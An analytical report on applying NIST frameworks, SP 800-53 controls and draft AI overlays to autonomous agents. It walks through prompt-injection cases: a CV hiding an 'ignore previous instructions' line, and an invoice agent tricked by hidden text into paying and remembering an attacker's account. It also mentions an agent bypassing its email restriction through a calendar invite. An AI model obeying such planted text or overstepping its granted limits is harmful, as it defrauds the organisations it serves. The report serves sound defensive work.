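# Can existing security standards give enforceable controls for autonomous AI agents?

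## Agents, security controls and three meanings of "enforceable"

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, using tools that surrounding software connects to it. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent with the goal of paying this month's suppliers may open a mailbox, look up an order, fill in a bank form and submit it without anyone having to approve each step. Organisations now give agents working credentials and let them read material from strangers. Most of the security standards these organisations follow were written when anything that logged in was either a person or a program that did the same thing every time. Whether these standards can control agents depends on how well their safeguards fit the ways agents go wrong, and on whether anyone can enforce those safeguards.

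Much of the relevant guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. The reference site *U.S. Standards System* describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency, so it publishes guidance and leaves enforcement to others.

### What an agent consists of

"AI agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, pointed out in a comment to NIST, but the working definitions overlap heavily. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA,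 uses nearly the same wording but refers to "SI agents", because US agencies have written "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" since 29 September 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint text by six cyber agencies in five countries, adds memory, outside data sources and privileges to the definition.

The parts work in a loop. The surrounding software assembles a prompt, a single text containing the developer's instructions, the task and whatever the agent has read so far. The model responds with more text, which may name a tool and the values to pass to it, such as the payment tool with an amount and an account number. The software then runs the tool, using credentials (a password, key or token) that it holds for the agent, and adds the result to the prompt for the next round. Memory is text that the software saves in one session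 and puts back into the prompt in a later one. The model has no direct access to the bank, because every action passes through ordinary code that a programmer can write to block it.

The most obvious strain on older controls is that an agent picks its own actions. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to NIST from the think tank CNAS, contrasts agents with traditional software, whose explicit logic gives the same output for the same input and which developers can therefore test exhaustively. In practice nobody tests a large program exhaustively either, but the difference is real. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters and varies from run to run, so nobody can write down in advance everything it might do. This makes it hard to write access rules that cover every case. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic,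 an agent that has no permission to send email gets its message across by writing it into a calendar invitation, using access the administrator had granted.

An agent also treats whatever it reads as a possible instruction. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

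David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 because many security professionals took prompt injection for an old problem, SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which tells the database engine which part is data so that the engine never executes it. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. Developers can mark a passage as data and train the model to treat it that way, which makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that they fail. David C concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, and that designers should assume some attacks will get through, whatever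 the success rate against a particular model.

An agent acts with permissions granted by a company or user, so it can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action in them. A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy bug, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises anyone who cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using one.

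### Laws, standards, frameworks and controls

A law binds everyone it covers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, for example, requires US federal agencies to protect their information systems. A standard is a published set of requirements or methods agreed by a recognised body, and it is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. One example is TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI, which covers the security of AI models and systems. A framework is a structured set of outcomes or practices for managing risk, usually without pass-or-fail requirements. The best-known example is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST, NSA and CISA cite one of its items when they advise organisations to limit an agent's access to what its tasks need.

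A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation must put in place, such as least privilege, which limits an account to the access its task needs. Least privilege recurs in nearly everything security agencies have written about agents. NIST's general catalogue of controls is SP 800-53. Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so they begin from a baseline, a set of controls for a given level of potential harm. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and a privacy baseline that applies at every level. NIST's glossary entry for *control baseline* describes such a set as a starting point for tailoring.

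An overlay is a baseline tailored once, for many organisations, to one kind of system or use. It is a fully specified set of controls, enhancements (additions that strengthen a control) and guidance. It can be stricter or more lenient than the original baseline, according to NIST's *overlay* entry. NIST is still writing overlays for AI systems, including agents.

These distinctions matter to an auditor because an organisation can always argue that it has achieved a broad outcome such as "manages access appropriately". It has much less room to argue about whether it meets a control that requires the payments account to reject any sum above $10,000.

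### Three ways to enforce a rule

People use "enforceable" to mean three things. A control is legally binding if a regulator, court or customer can penalise failure to comply. It is auditable if an outsider can determine from evidence whether the organisation meets it. It is technically enforced if a mechanism blocks the forbidden action whatever the user wants. For an agent, the mechanism must also block the action whatever the model outputs, so it has to sit outside the model.

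A rule can be enforceable in one of these senses but not the others. For an example outside AI, suppose a contract forbids a supplier's staff to share passwords. The rule is binding because the customer can end the contract over a breach. But two people who use one password can leave the same login records as one person who uses it twice, and NIST concedes that very few technical controls can detect and prevent deliberate sharing.

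NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set a minimum of 15 characters for a password used as the only proof of identity. The rule uses the word "shall", which standards writers reserve for requirements, but it binds only organisations that must follow the guidelines under a law, an order or a contract. A small private firm might adopt the rule voluntarily while using an old login system that accepts shorter passwords but records the length of each new one. An outside reviewer could count the failures in that record, so the rule would be auditable. But nobody could penalise the firm for those failures, and the system would not stop an employee from setting an eight-character password.

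Suppose the firm then replaces the system with one that rejects short passwords. The firm keeps the settings private, retains no record and lets no outsider try the login page. The rule is now technically enforced every time, but the firm has no legal duty to follow it and outsiders have no evidence to examine.

With agents, the easiest mistake is to treat a written instruction as a technical barrier. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that operators use both. Operators should give agents instructions that set out the scope and limits of the task, and where possible should also use a monitored gateway to restrict network access to a list of permitted destinations. The gateway blocks connections to any other destination. The instructions are only more text in the prompt, and a prompt injection has roughly as much influence on the agent as they do. David C likewise advises designers to rely on "deterministic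 (non-LLM) safeguards", meaning ordinary code that gives the same result every time. The three US agencies' recommendations are voluntary, so they do not legally require even the gateway, which is technically the stronger measure.

### When a control is specific to agents

An agent-specific control addresses a risk that arises because the system chooses its own actions, rather than a risk common to all software. NIST drew a similar boundary in its request for information. It asked about risks from the embedded model: attacks through the data the model learns from or reads, planted backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objective without any tampering. It set aside flaws that agents share with other programs, such as weaknesses in login mechanisms or memory management.

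The test is whether the risk would remain if a conventional program with the same accounts and tools replaced the agent. Encryption of the supplier database is a general control, because a thief could copy an unencrypted file regardless of which program used it. A rule that withdraws the payment tool while a model is processing an outsider's email is agent-specific, because a conventional payment program does not follow instructions written in the text of an email. David C takes the idea for this rule from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, who proposed that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

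Finance departments have long told clerks to telephone a supplier before accepting new bank details, because the written request may come from a fraudster. Oddly, the test counts this old precaution as agent-specific when it is applied to an agent. Agents have brought into software the human weakness of being deceived by messages, so some of the best remedies may come from procedures that organisations wrote for staff. This fits *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement among NIST's respondents that established security principles remain relevant and need adapting.

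### An agent that pays invoices

An imaginary company runs an accounts agent. The agent reads supplier emails, checks each invoice against the company's purchase orders, and may pay invoices of up to $10,000 without asking anyone. It has its own login for the mailbox, permission to read the purchase orders, and a payment tool that rejects larger sums. It keeps short notes on each supplier between sessions.

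One morning an email arrives with an invoice for $8,400, apparently from a supplier that the company uses, for goods that it did order. An attacker has added a line of white text on the white background. The line tells the agent that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and asks it to update its notes. A person looking at the email would see a normal invoice. The agent then proceeds as follows:

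1. It logs in to the mailbox with valid credentials and opens the email.
2. The surrounding software discards the formatting and puts all the text, white line included, into the prompt.
3. The model calls the purchase-order tool, which returns a matching supplier, order and amount.
4. The model calls the payment tool with the amount from the invoice and the account number from the hidden line.
5. The payment tool checks the credentials and the limit, finds both in order, and sends the money.
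6. The agent saves the new account number in its notes.

Every login is valid and every step lies within the agent's permissions. Nobody stole a password, and the log shows a matching invoice and a payment under the limit. The company has been more careful than the one in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, which gave its agent far too much access. Least privilege helps by capping the loss from each payment at $10,000, but it doesn't limit the number of emails. Because the agent's notes now contain a false entry, it may pay the attacker again next month, even if the real supplier sends an honest invoice with no hidden text. Anthropic describes this pattern as persistent memory poisoning, in which the agent acts on the false entry long after the checks on incoming text have finished. The six cyber agencies would probably object to the whole arrangement, since they advise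 organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Even the name for this event is unsettled. The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". Anthropic argues that this fits agents badly, because an agent that misuses access its owner granted is arguably acting with lawful authority. But the definition also covers violations of law or security policy, which include a fraudulent payment. Anthropic's objection has more force where there is no attacker and the agent misjudges what its user wanted. For such cases NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "SI control incident", meaning significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies or controls. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. But they count an action that results from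 prompt injection as instructed by the attacker, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. The same $8,400 in the wrong account could therefore belong to either category, depending on whether the agent misjudged its task or followed an attacker's instructions. The official vocabulary for the attacks is also still in draft. In November NIST released a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), with an index of attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

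A control that helped this company would have to do at least one of these things:

- prevent payment to a new bank account until someone has confirmed it with the supplier, through contact details already on file;
- prevent a model that is processing an outsider's text from using the payment tool;
- prevent a series of payments, each below $10,000, from adding up to a large loss;
- record the full text that the model received, hidden line included, and the origin of each value in the payment, in a log that the agent cannot alter;
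- reverse the payment, or hold it for long enough that someone can cancel it;
- reverse the change to the agent's notes.

The company could still automate payments without giving the model access to the payment tool. One component could extract the invoice number and amount from the email, and ordinary code could then check the order and pay the account on file, ignoring any account number in the message. Hayum and colleagues class fund transfers as irreversible, unlike draft emails or pending code changes, so the company would do better to delay a suspicious payment than to count on recovering it.

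Human approval is the control that would reduce efficiency most if applied widely. Anthropic warns that much of the efficiency benefit disappears if a person must approve every action. That is a fair objection to checking every invoice, but a weak one to checking changed bank details, since suppliers seldom change banks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Approvers will probably miss a changed account number unless the approval screen shows the change, because the original email will look like an ordinary invoice for goods the company ordered.

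## NIST's frameworks, its control catalogue and the unfinished overlays for agents

An organisation applying NIST's guidance to an AI agent has to move from general documents to specific ones. The AI Risk Management Framework and the Cyber AI Profile describe desired outcomes. SP 800-53, the control catalogue, contains safeguards that an auditor can check, and NIST is writing overlays that adapt them to AI. The overlay for agents comes last in NIST's plan, and at the start of December 2026 the project page listed no draft.

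### Outcomes that nobody can fail

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out what the system is for and what could go wrong), measure (test it and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). Each function is divided into short statements of desired results. Under Measure 2.7, for example, an AI system's "security and resilience" are "evaluated and documented".

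Suppose the company with the invoice agent tests it with emails containing hidden instructions, finds that it follows them, and documents the result. The company has then achieved Measure 2.7, even if it deploys the agent unchanged.

Measure 2.6 calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. This looks stricter, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself, so a company that accepts losing $8,400 now and then is within it. That is reasonable as management, since finance departments write off bad debts every year, but it leaves an outsider with little to check except whether the paperwork exists.

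NIST says the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist", and users may adopt as many of them as they choose. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the framework is voluntary and NIST is revising it. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024 and a concept note for operators of critical infrastructure in April 2026.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers only security. It adds advice on AI to each outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, considering three angles: securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Under the outcome on access, PR.AA-05, an organisation sets permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and builds in least privilege and separation of duties (splitting a sensitive job so that no one person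 can complete it alone). For agents, the profile adds that an organisation should grant only the permissions an agent's role requires. This is sound advice. However, the profile's statement that AI systems "may need a new set of policies to govern their permissions" sets no requirement that an organisation could fail to meet.

Their advice on incidents fits the invoice agent less well. They suggest procedures for reducing a model's access, finding the problem in the logs and restoring a stable backup of the model or perhaps an earlier dataset. But the fraud left the company's model unchanged, so restoring it would not remove the false entry from the agent's notes.

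The references may be the most useful part of the profile. For each outcome, Megas and colleagues list controls from SP 800-53, such as AC-3 and AC-6 for access and IA-9 for identity, so a reader who wants something testable can look up those controls in the catalogue.

The profile is also unfinished. Megas and colleagues published it on 16 December 2025 as an "initial preliminary draft" and took comments until 30 January 2026. ClearanceJobs, a careers and news site for people with US security clearances, reported that a fuller public draft would follow early in 2026. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November its renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still showed the status "Reviewing Comments".

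### From a catalogue to a test

SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families, such as Access Control (AC), Identification and Authentication (IA) and System and Information Integrity (SI). Each control opens with a requirement. AC-3, for instance, requires a system to enforce the access permissions the organisation has approved. Many requirements contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, for details such as how often to scan for weaknesses. A discussion then explains the control and gives examples but adds nothing to the requirement. Enhancements, numbered in brackets, strengthen the control. For example, AC-3(2) requires two people to authorise actions the organisation specifies.

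To choose its baseline, an organisation first rates the system's impact. Under FIPS 199, a federal standard for categorising systems, the impact is low if the potential harm is limited, moderate if it is serious, and high if it is severe or catastrophic. In the companion volume SP 800-53B, the low baseline has about 150 controls and enhancements, the moderate one about 290 and the high one about 370. A system that pays suppliers would probably count as moderate, at least at a company that could survive a few weeks of disruption.

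The organisation then tailors the baseline to its own circumstances. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) list the main ways to do this in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, the slides for a NIST webinar. An organisation can drop controls that do not apply, such as server-room locks for a company that rents all its computing. It can use a compensating control where the original is impractical. It can also fill in the values a control leaves blank and add detail on how to implement it.

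Another companion, SP 800-53A, explains how to audit the result. It breaks each requirement into statements that are either true or false of the system, and gives assessors three methods for checking them: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing the mechanism. Assessors mark each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". An assessor checking AC-3 at the invoice company might read the payment tool's settings, ask the administrator who approved the $10,000 limit, and then try to pay $10,001 to see whether the tool refuses.

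The frameworks have no equivalent of this step, and Pillitteri and Vassilev give this gap as a reason for the overlay project. They write that guidelines for securing AI are often "very high-level" and that organisations need guidelines that assessors can apply consistently. They expect the AI overlays to reuse the existing assessment procedures.

The invoice company would pass this test of AC-3. The fraudulent payment was for $8,400.

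### The invoice agent against six controls

How well the catalogue fits agents depends on the wording of particular controls, and six are especially relevant to the invoice agent. NIST has not yet adapted any of the six to agents. The closest it has come is an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), published in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). The outline's list of controls is incomplete, so a control missing from it may still appear in the overlay for agents.

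| Control | Lowest baseline that includes it | Treatment in the outline for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Low | Proposed, no text yet |
| AC-6, least privilege | Moderate | Full entry, which mentions AI agents |
| IA-9, service identification and authentication | None | Absent |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | High | Absent |
| SI-10, information input validation | Moderate | Proposed, no text yet |
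| SC-7, boundary protection | Low | Full entry for one enhancement, SC-7(10) |

In the outline, NIST assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. If the overlay for agents rests on the same assumption, it will have to add IA-9 and AU-10 by name, because the moderate baseline contains neither.

Access enforcement (AC-3) stops the agent from doing anything its account may not do. The agent cannot pay $12,000 or delete a purchase order, however persuasive the email. But the company's permissions cover only who is acting and the kind of action, so they did not stop an attacker from steering the agent into paying an invoice, which it is allowed to do. The company needs a permission that also depends on the account number. The payment tool should refuse any account missing from an approved supplier file that the agent's login cannot change. An overlay could achieve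 much of this with existing text by selecting AC-3(2), the two-person rule, which no baseline includes, and filling its blank with "changes to a supplier's bank details".

Least privilege (AC-6) limits what an attacker can reach through the agent. For example, an agent without access to the payroll cannot leak anyone's salary. The control helps less when the task itself is dangerous, such as paying invoices that arrive by email, because the agent needs both the mailbox and the payment tool. In its entry for AC-6, NIST expects access to "change throughout the lifecycle", meaning the months or years in which an organisation trains, deploys and maintains a model, but an agent's access may need to change between steps of a single task. An overlay could bar any session containing text from outside the organisation from using the payment credential. An assessor could test this by emailing the agent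 and checking which tools the surrounding software then offers to the model. The overlay should also require a daily limit on the agent's payments.

A neighbouring control, AC-5, already comes close to covering the fraud. It is in the moderate baseline and requires an organisation to separate duties that one person should not combine, such as entering a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier. But AC-5 refers to the duties of individuals, so whether it applies to an agent may depend on how strict the assessor is. An overlay could make it cover agents explicitly by adding "and agents" to the wording.

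Service identification and authentication (IA-9) requires the services and applications that an organisation names to prove their identity before they communicate. It would stop an attacker's program from posing as the payment tool or as the agent. It would not stop the invoice fraud, where every program is genuine, because it verifies the mail server and not whoever wrote the email. IA-9 is still worth having, mainly because other controls depend on it. A rule about what the agent may do, for example, is hard to apply if the agent shares a login with a clerk. An overlay would have to name agents and their tools as the services and applications covered, and require each agent to have its own identity, separate from that of any person it acts for. It would also have to settle whether an agent keeps its identity when someone replaces the model inside it. If it does, the new model would inherit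 the old one's permissions and might use them quite differently.

Non-repudiation (AU-10) requires evidence, strong enough to settle a dispute, that a person or a process acting for a person performed certain actions. It doesn't prevent those actions, but it helps the company prove them afterwards. A digital signature on the payment order would show the company's bank or insurer that the agent made the payment, but nobody doubts that. The company needs to know where the account number came from, which the signature wouldn't show.

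An overlay would therefore also have to require evidence of where each value in a payment came from and of every change to the agent's notes. Ordinary software could produce much of this evidence by searching everything the model received for the account number, without relying on the model's explanation. The wording could follow AU-10(1), a control enhancement that ties information to the identity of whoever produced it.

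Information input validation (SI-10) offers little protection against hostile emails. It requires a system to check that inputs match their specification, such as the permitted characters, length and range of values. That works for a field in a form, but an email is free text with no specification to violate, and the attacker's account number has the right number of digits. Filtering out invisible text would stop this attack, but the attacker could put the same line in visible text on page four of the next invoice.

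Two enhancements to SI-10 add stricter requirements. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The company could use it to refuse emailed invoices and accept only structured files from registered suppliers, which would stop the fraud unless the attacker broke into a supplier's system. But the agent could then no longer read emails, the job the company bought it for. SI-10(6) requires a system to prevent injections of untrusted data, and its discussion suggests using a parameterised interface. Such interfaces prevent SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent, so an organisation that applied SI-10(6) to its agent's prompt would be committing to a requirement that nobody knows how to meet.

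NIST comes close to the same mistake in its outline. The entry for SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, recommends checking incoming data for system-level commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable advice for a model that predicts when a machine will break down, because a command looks nothing like a sensor reading. It would mislead in an overlay for agents, because a supplier might ordinarily write "we have changed banks". It would be better for the overlay to apply SI-10 to the model's request to the payment tool instead. That request has specified fields, so ordinary code can compare the account number with the supplier file.

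Boundary protection (SC-7) requires an organisation to monitor and control communications at a system's external interfaces and at key internal ones. The moderate baseline adds SC-7(5), which blocks all network traffic except what the organisation has allowed. This would stop an agent tricked by an email from sending the supplier list to an unknown server. It would not stop payment of the fraudulent invoice, because the invoice arrives through the mail gateway and the money leaves over the connection to the bank, and the company has to allow both.

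NIST's outline applies SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration (the removal of data by an attacker), to the model and its training data, but the invoice attacker wants neither. For an agent, the important boundary is between the model and its tools. SC-7 already covers key internal interfaces, so an overlay could define every tool call and every change to memory as such an interface and require each to pass through a gateway that the agent cannot bypass.

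Most of these gaps are blanks that haven't been filled in, enhancements that no baseline includes, or a few missing words about scope. Only SI-10(6), when applied to a prompt, requires something that engineers cannot do. This is encouraging for the overlay project, because overlays exist to fill in blanks, add enhancements and clarify scope.

### The overlay project so far

NIST's project to write control overlays for AI systems grew out of feedback at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper with five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines agent systems as those that can make decisions and act "with limited human supervision" toward complex goals.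 In the multi-agent case, the agents also coordinate their actions.

The paper's example of an agent is more modest than that definition. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Guide for AI Security Control Overlays* describes the example as an office assistant for menial tasks such as creating calendar entries. Even this assistant is riskier than it sounds, as Anthropic's example of the calendar invitation showed.

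NIST at first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and to take the use cases one at a time. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, prepared for discussion at a workshop on the 14th. Under a new schedule released with the outline, NIST would issue public drafts of an overview, IR 8605, and of the predictive overlay, IR 8605A, by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. Volumes on generative AI and on developers would follow, and then IR 8605D, which covers single agents and groups of agents. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

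On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), to comply with the September executive order. On 2 December the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered the concept paper and the outline, the same two documents as in January. NIST had aimed to publish the first public drafts five months earlier.

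The delay may have one advantage for agents, because NIST's method starts from its taxonomy of attacks on AI and looks for controls that counter each one, and the edition with an index of attacks on agents came out only in November. In their webinar, Pillitteri and Vassilev demonstrated the method on model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model so that it behaves wrongly. They listed eleven controls that might help, including least privilege, integrity checks on software and supply chain controls, then asked which of these an organisation already had and whether they covered the AI system. They named indirect prompt injection among the risks of generative AI but did not work through it. Model poisoning is easier to match to controls in the catalogue, because protecting a model file from tampering is much like protecting any other file.

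The outline does show how NIST intends to structure an entry. The entry for AC-6 first lists the control as part of the moderate baseline and states that it applies continuously, from the training of a model to its maintenance. It then gives the assumption that the organisation may already manage access to the AI system through its general identity system. NIST can tailor a control by changing its requirement, filling in its blanks or revising its discussion. For AC-6 it revises only the discussion, which now says that least privilege applies to people and to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and that organisations "consider" giving separate identities to training pipelines, to the services that run the model and to the agents that monitor it. The entry ends with the taxonomy's code numbers for the relevant attacks.

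An auditor cannot easily enforce the word "consider", and the outline has the same weakness throughout. NIST wrote full entries for eleven controls and enhancements. All eleven revise the discussion, but none changes a requirement. One entry, on vulnerability scanning, also fills in a blank by recommending a scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model and at intervals the organisation chooses. An assessor's true-or-false statements come from the requirement and its blanks, so an organisation could ignore the new text in the other ten entries and still receive the same findings. An overlay for agents written this way would give good advice to engineers willing to follow it, but it would not make the invoice company's audit harder to pass.

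The outline may be a poor guide to the final text, since NIST meant its entries only to illustrate the level of detail. NIST also asked reviewers whether it should add controls that SP 800-53 lacks, and promised to reconsider its assumption about the moderate baseline. One of the two use cases should lead NIST to use stronger wording, because it involves a model that screens job applicants' CVs, which come from the public. However, a model that only scores candidates cannot follow hidden instructions as a language model can.

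NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays, and Pillitteri and Vassilev said that any interested party may write one. The invoice company, or preferably its trade association, could draft an overlay without waiting for NIST, including AC-3(2), IA-9 and AU-10 with the blanks filled in. An assessor could then check the company against it using existing procedures. However, the company could drop the overlay at any time unless a customer's contract required it.

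### Is an agent ordinary software?

Pillitteri and Vassilev start from the view that controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". The invoice example supports this view, because a supplier file that the agent cannot edit, a daily limit and a gateway in front of each tool are all ordinary code. They would work equally well if a clerk or a simple script requested the payment.

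Critics reply that the similarity ends at the model. Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security company AppOmni, told ClearanceJobs that the Cyber AI Profile lacks guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. Ruzzi said that AI sets the "hyperparameters" in such systems, so people cannot control them deterministically in the way some of NIST's guidance suggests. Hyperparameters are normally settings that a developer picks before training a model, but the objection makes sense for the instructions that one agent writes for another.

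Suppose the invoice company has one agent read the emails and a second one make the payments. The second agent never sees the hidden text. It receives the attacker's account number from the first agent, which has a valid identity, and has less reason to doubt the number than if it had read the email. The company has formally separated the duties, but the fraud still succeeds unless the payment tool checks the account independently.

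Megas and colleagues partly concede this point, writing that AI behaviour tends to be more "contextual, dynamic, opaque, and harder to predict" than that of other computer systems. This matters most for assessment. An assessor can learn nearly everything about the payment limit from one attempt to pay $10,001, but very little about the model from one email with hidden text, because the model may ignore that text today and obey a slightly different version tomorrow. NIST proposes that the predictive overlay include SI-10(3), which requires an organisation to verify that a system behaves predictably when it receives invalid input. A payment tool can meet that requirement, but it is hard to see how a language model could.

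Evidence about a model also goes out of date. In its entry on analysing the impact of changes, NIST warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior". An assessor can usually rely on last year's test of a payment limit if nobody has changed the code, but a new model version or a reworded instruction may be enough to invalidate a test of an agent.

So the view of AI as ordinary software holds for the code around the model, which is also the only place an organisation can enforce controls. It is weaker for the model itself, and weakest where agents mix things the catalogue has always kept apart. The clearest case is configuration management, which treats a system's settings separately from its data. CM-2 requires an organisation to keep an approved record of how its system is set up, and CM-3 requires it to review changes before they take effect. In its outline,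 NIST extends CM-2 to models, data pipelines and machine-learning software. An agent's notes don't fit clearly into either category. They look like data because the agent writes them as it works, but they also determine what it does later, as a setting would. When the invoice agent saved the attacker's account number, it changed its own future behaviour without anyone's approval.

If the overlay treats the agent's notes as configuration, a person will have to approve every one, and the agent will hardly be able to work. If it treats them as data, CM-3 will not require anyone to review them. A workable rule would probably divide them by content. Bank details would go into the supplier file, under change control, while the agent could still record without approval that a supplier prefers to send invoices on Fridays.

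## What practitioners told NIST in 2026

While other NIST staff worked on the overlays, NIST's AI centre asked the people who build and use agents what guidance they needed. The centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a request for information on 8 January 2026 and gave the public until 9 March to answer.

NIST grouped its questions under five headings: threats to agents, practices that reduce them, methods for assessing a particular agent, ways to limit and monitor where it acts, and priorities for research and government help. It confined the request to agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the system. That covers an agent that pays invoices but not a chatbot that only answers questions about them. Respondents short of time could focus on nine questions. One asked which existing security frameworks are most relevant and where established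 practice might not suit agents. Another asked whether companies can undo what an agent has done. NIST (2026) said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines when it announced the request.

### Who answered, and what their answers are worth

Published counts of the comments NIST received differ by a factor of more than ten. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported comments from more than 930 organisations and individuals, citing the consultation's public docket. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest from the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, puts the number of "substantive" comments at over 80.

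The docket's total of 930 and the digest's count of 80 can both be right, because the docket total includes every submission and the digest covers only those it treats as substantive. The digest doesn't define that term, and it describes its selection as filings "of interest to tech policy nerds". Its list of about 70 filers omits at least two detailed responses, from Hayum and colleagues at CNAS and from the Future of Life Institute, so 80 is probably too low. But none of the filings it links to has a docket number above 535, although NIST had promised to post every relevant comment that arrived on time, so many of the 930 may have been duplicates, late or off the subject.

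In May, Riggs and colleagues published NIST's own summary of the responses as NIST AI 800-5. They report wide agreement among commenters that agents pose new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Commenters also wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

The first two findings need some caution because NIST's questions invited them. NIST asked what "unique" threats agents face and how much those threats create barriers to adoption. People who considered agents ordinary software with overstated risks had little reason to respond. The demand for implementation guidance is more informative because it came in response to an open question. NIST also heard it at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, where participants wanted practical resources, especially for smaller organisations.

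A consultation on security also attracts companies that sell it. Several of the recommendations in Wallsten and Oh Lam's digest sit close to the business of the company making them:

| Company | Recommendation to NIST | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Treat agents as "first-class digital identities" | Login and identity management |
| GoDaddy | A naming service for agents, based on internet domains | Domain names |
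| Elastic | A security centre that learns how agents normally behave, isolates suspicious ones and reverses their actions | Search and security monitoring software |
| Docusign | Human checkpoints before major steps, such as renewing a $1 million contract | Electronic signatures and contract software |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, summarized Amazon's filing in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which sets out the company's principles and then explains how its product Bedrock AgentCore implements them.

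Vendors' advice can be self-interested and still correct, so a reasonable test is whether people with nothing to sell give the same advice. AWS's main recommendation, to put controls outside the model, easily meets this test because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says much the same. The digest contains no comparable support for GoDaddy's naming service.

NIST asked how widely developers and deployers had adopted existing frameworks, but a consultation can't show how common a practice is, because the filers choose themselves and aren't a proper sample. Most filers in the digest are technology vendors, trade associations and research groups. Few are ordinary businesses like the company in the invoice example. The filers' accounts of threats also rest partly on expert judgement. Anthropic (2026) says the attack types it lists come from its own research and staged attacks "rather than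 observed incidents".

Anthropic offered data on how people supervise agents. Experienced users of its coding agent let it act without approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often. The company concludes that oversight has shifted rather than decreased. The data cover individual users of one company's product, and Anthropic concedes that no single company's users are representative, so the figures are weak evidence of how organisations govern agents. They are also a poor guide to supervising payments, because an accounts clerk who interrupts an agent late has to ask a fraudster's bank to return the money, while a programmer can simply restore the previous version of a file.

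### A barrier outside the model

Commenters most consistently described a lack of reliable enforcement when the model is the only barrier. Wallsten and Oh Lam name Perplexity (an AI search company), Elastic and CrowdStrike (a security company) among those who want at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Two research groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Foundation for American Innovation, cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and succeed more than 90% of the time.

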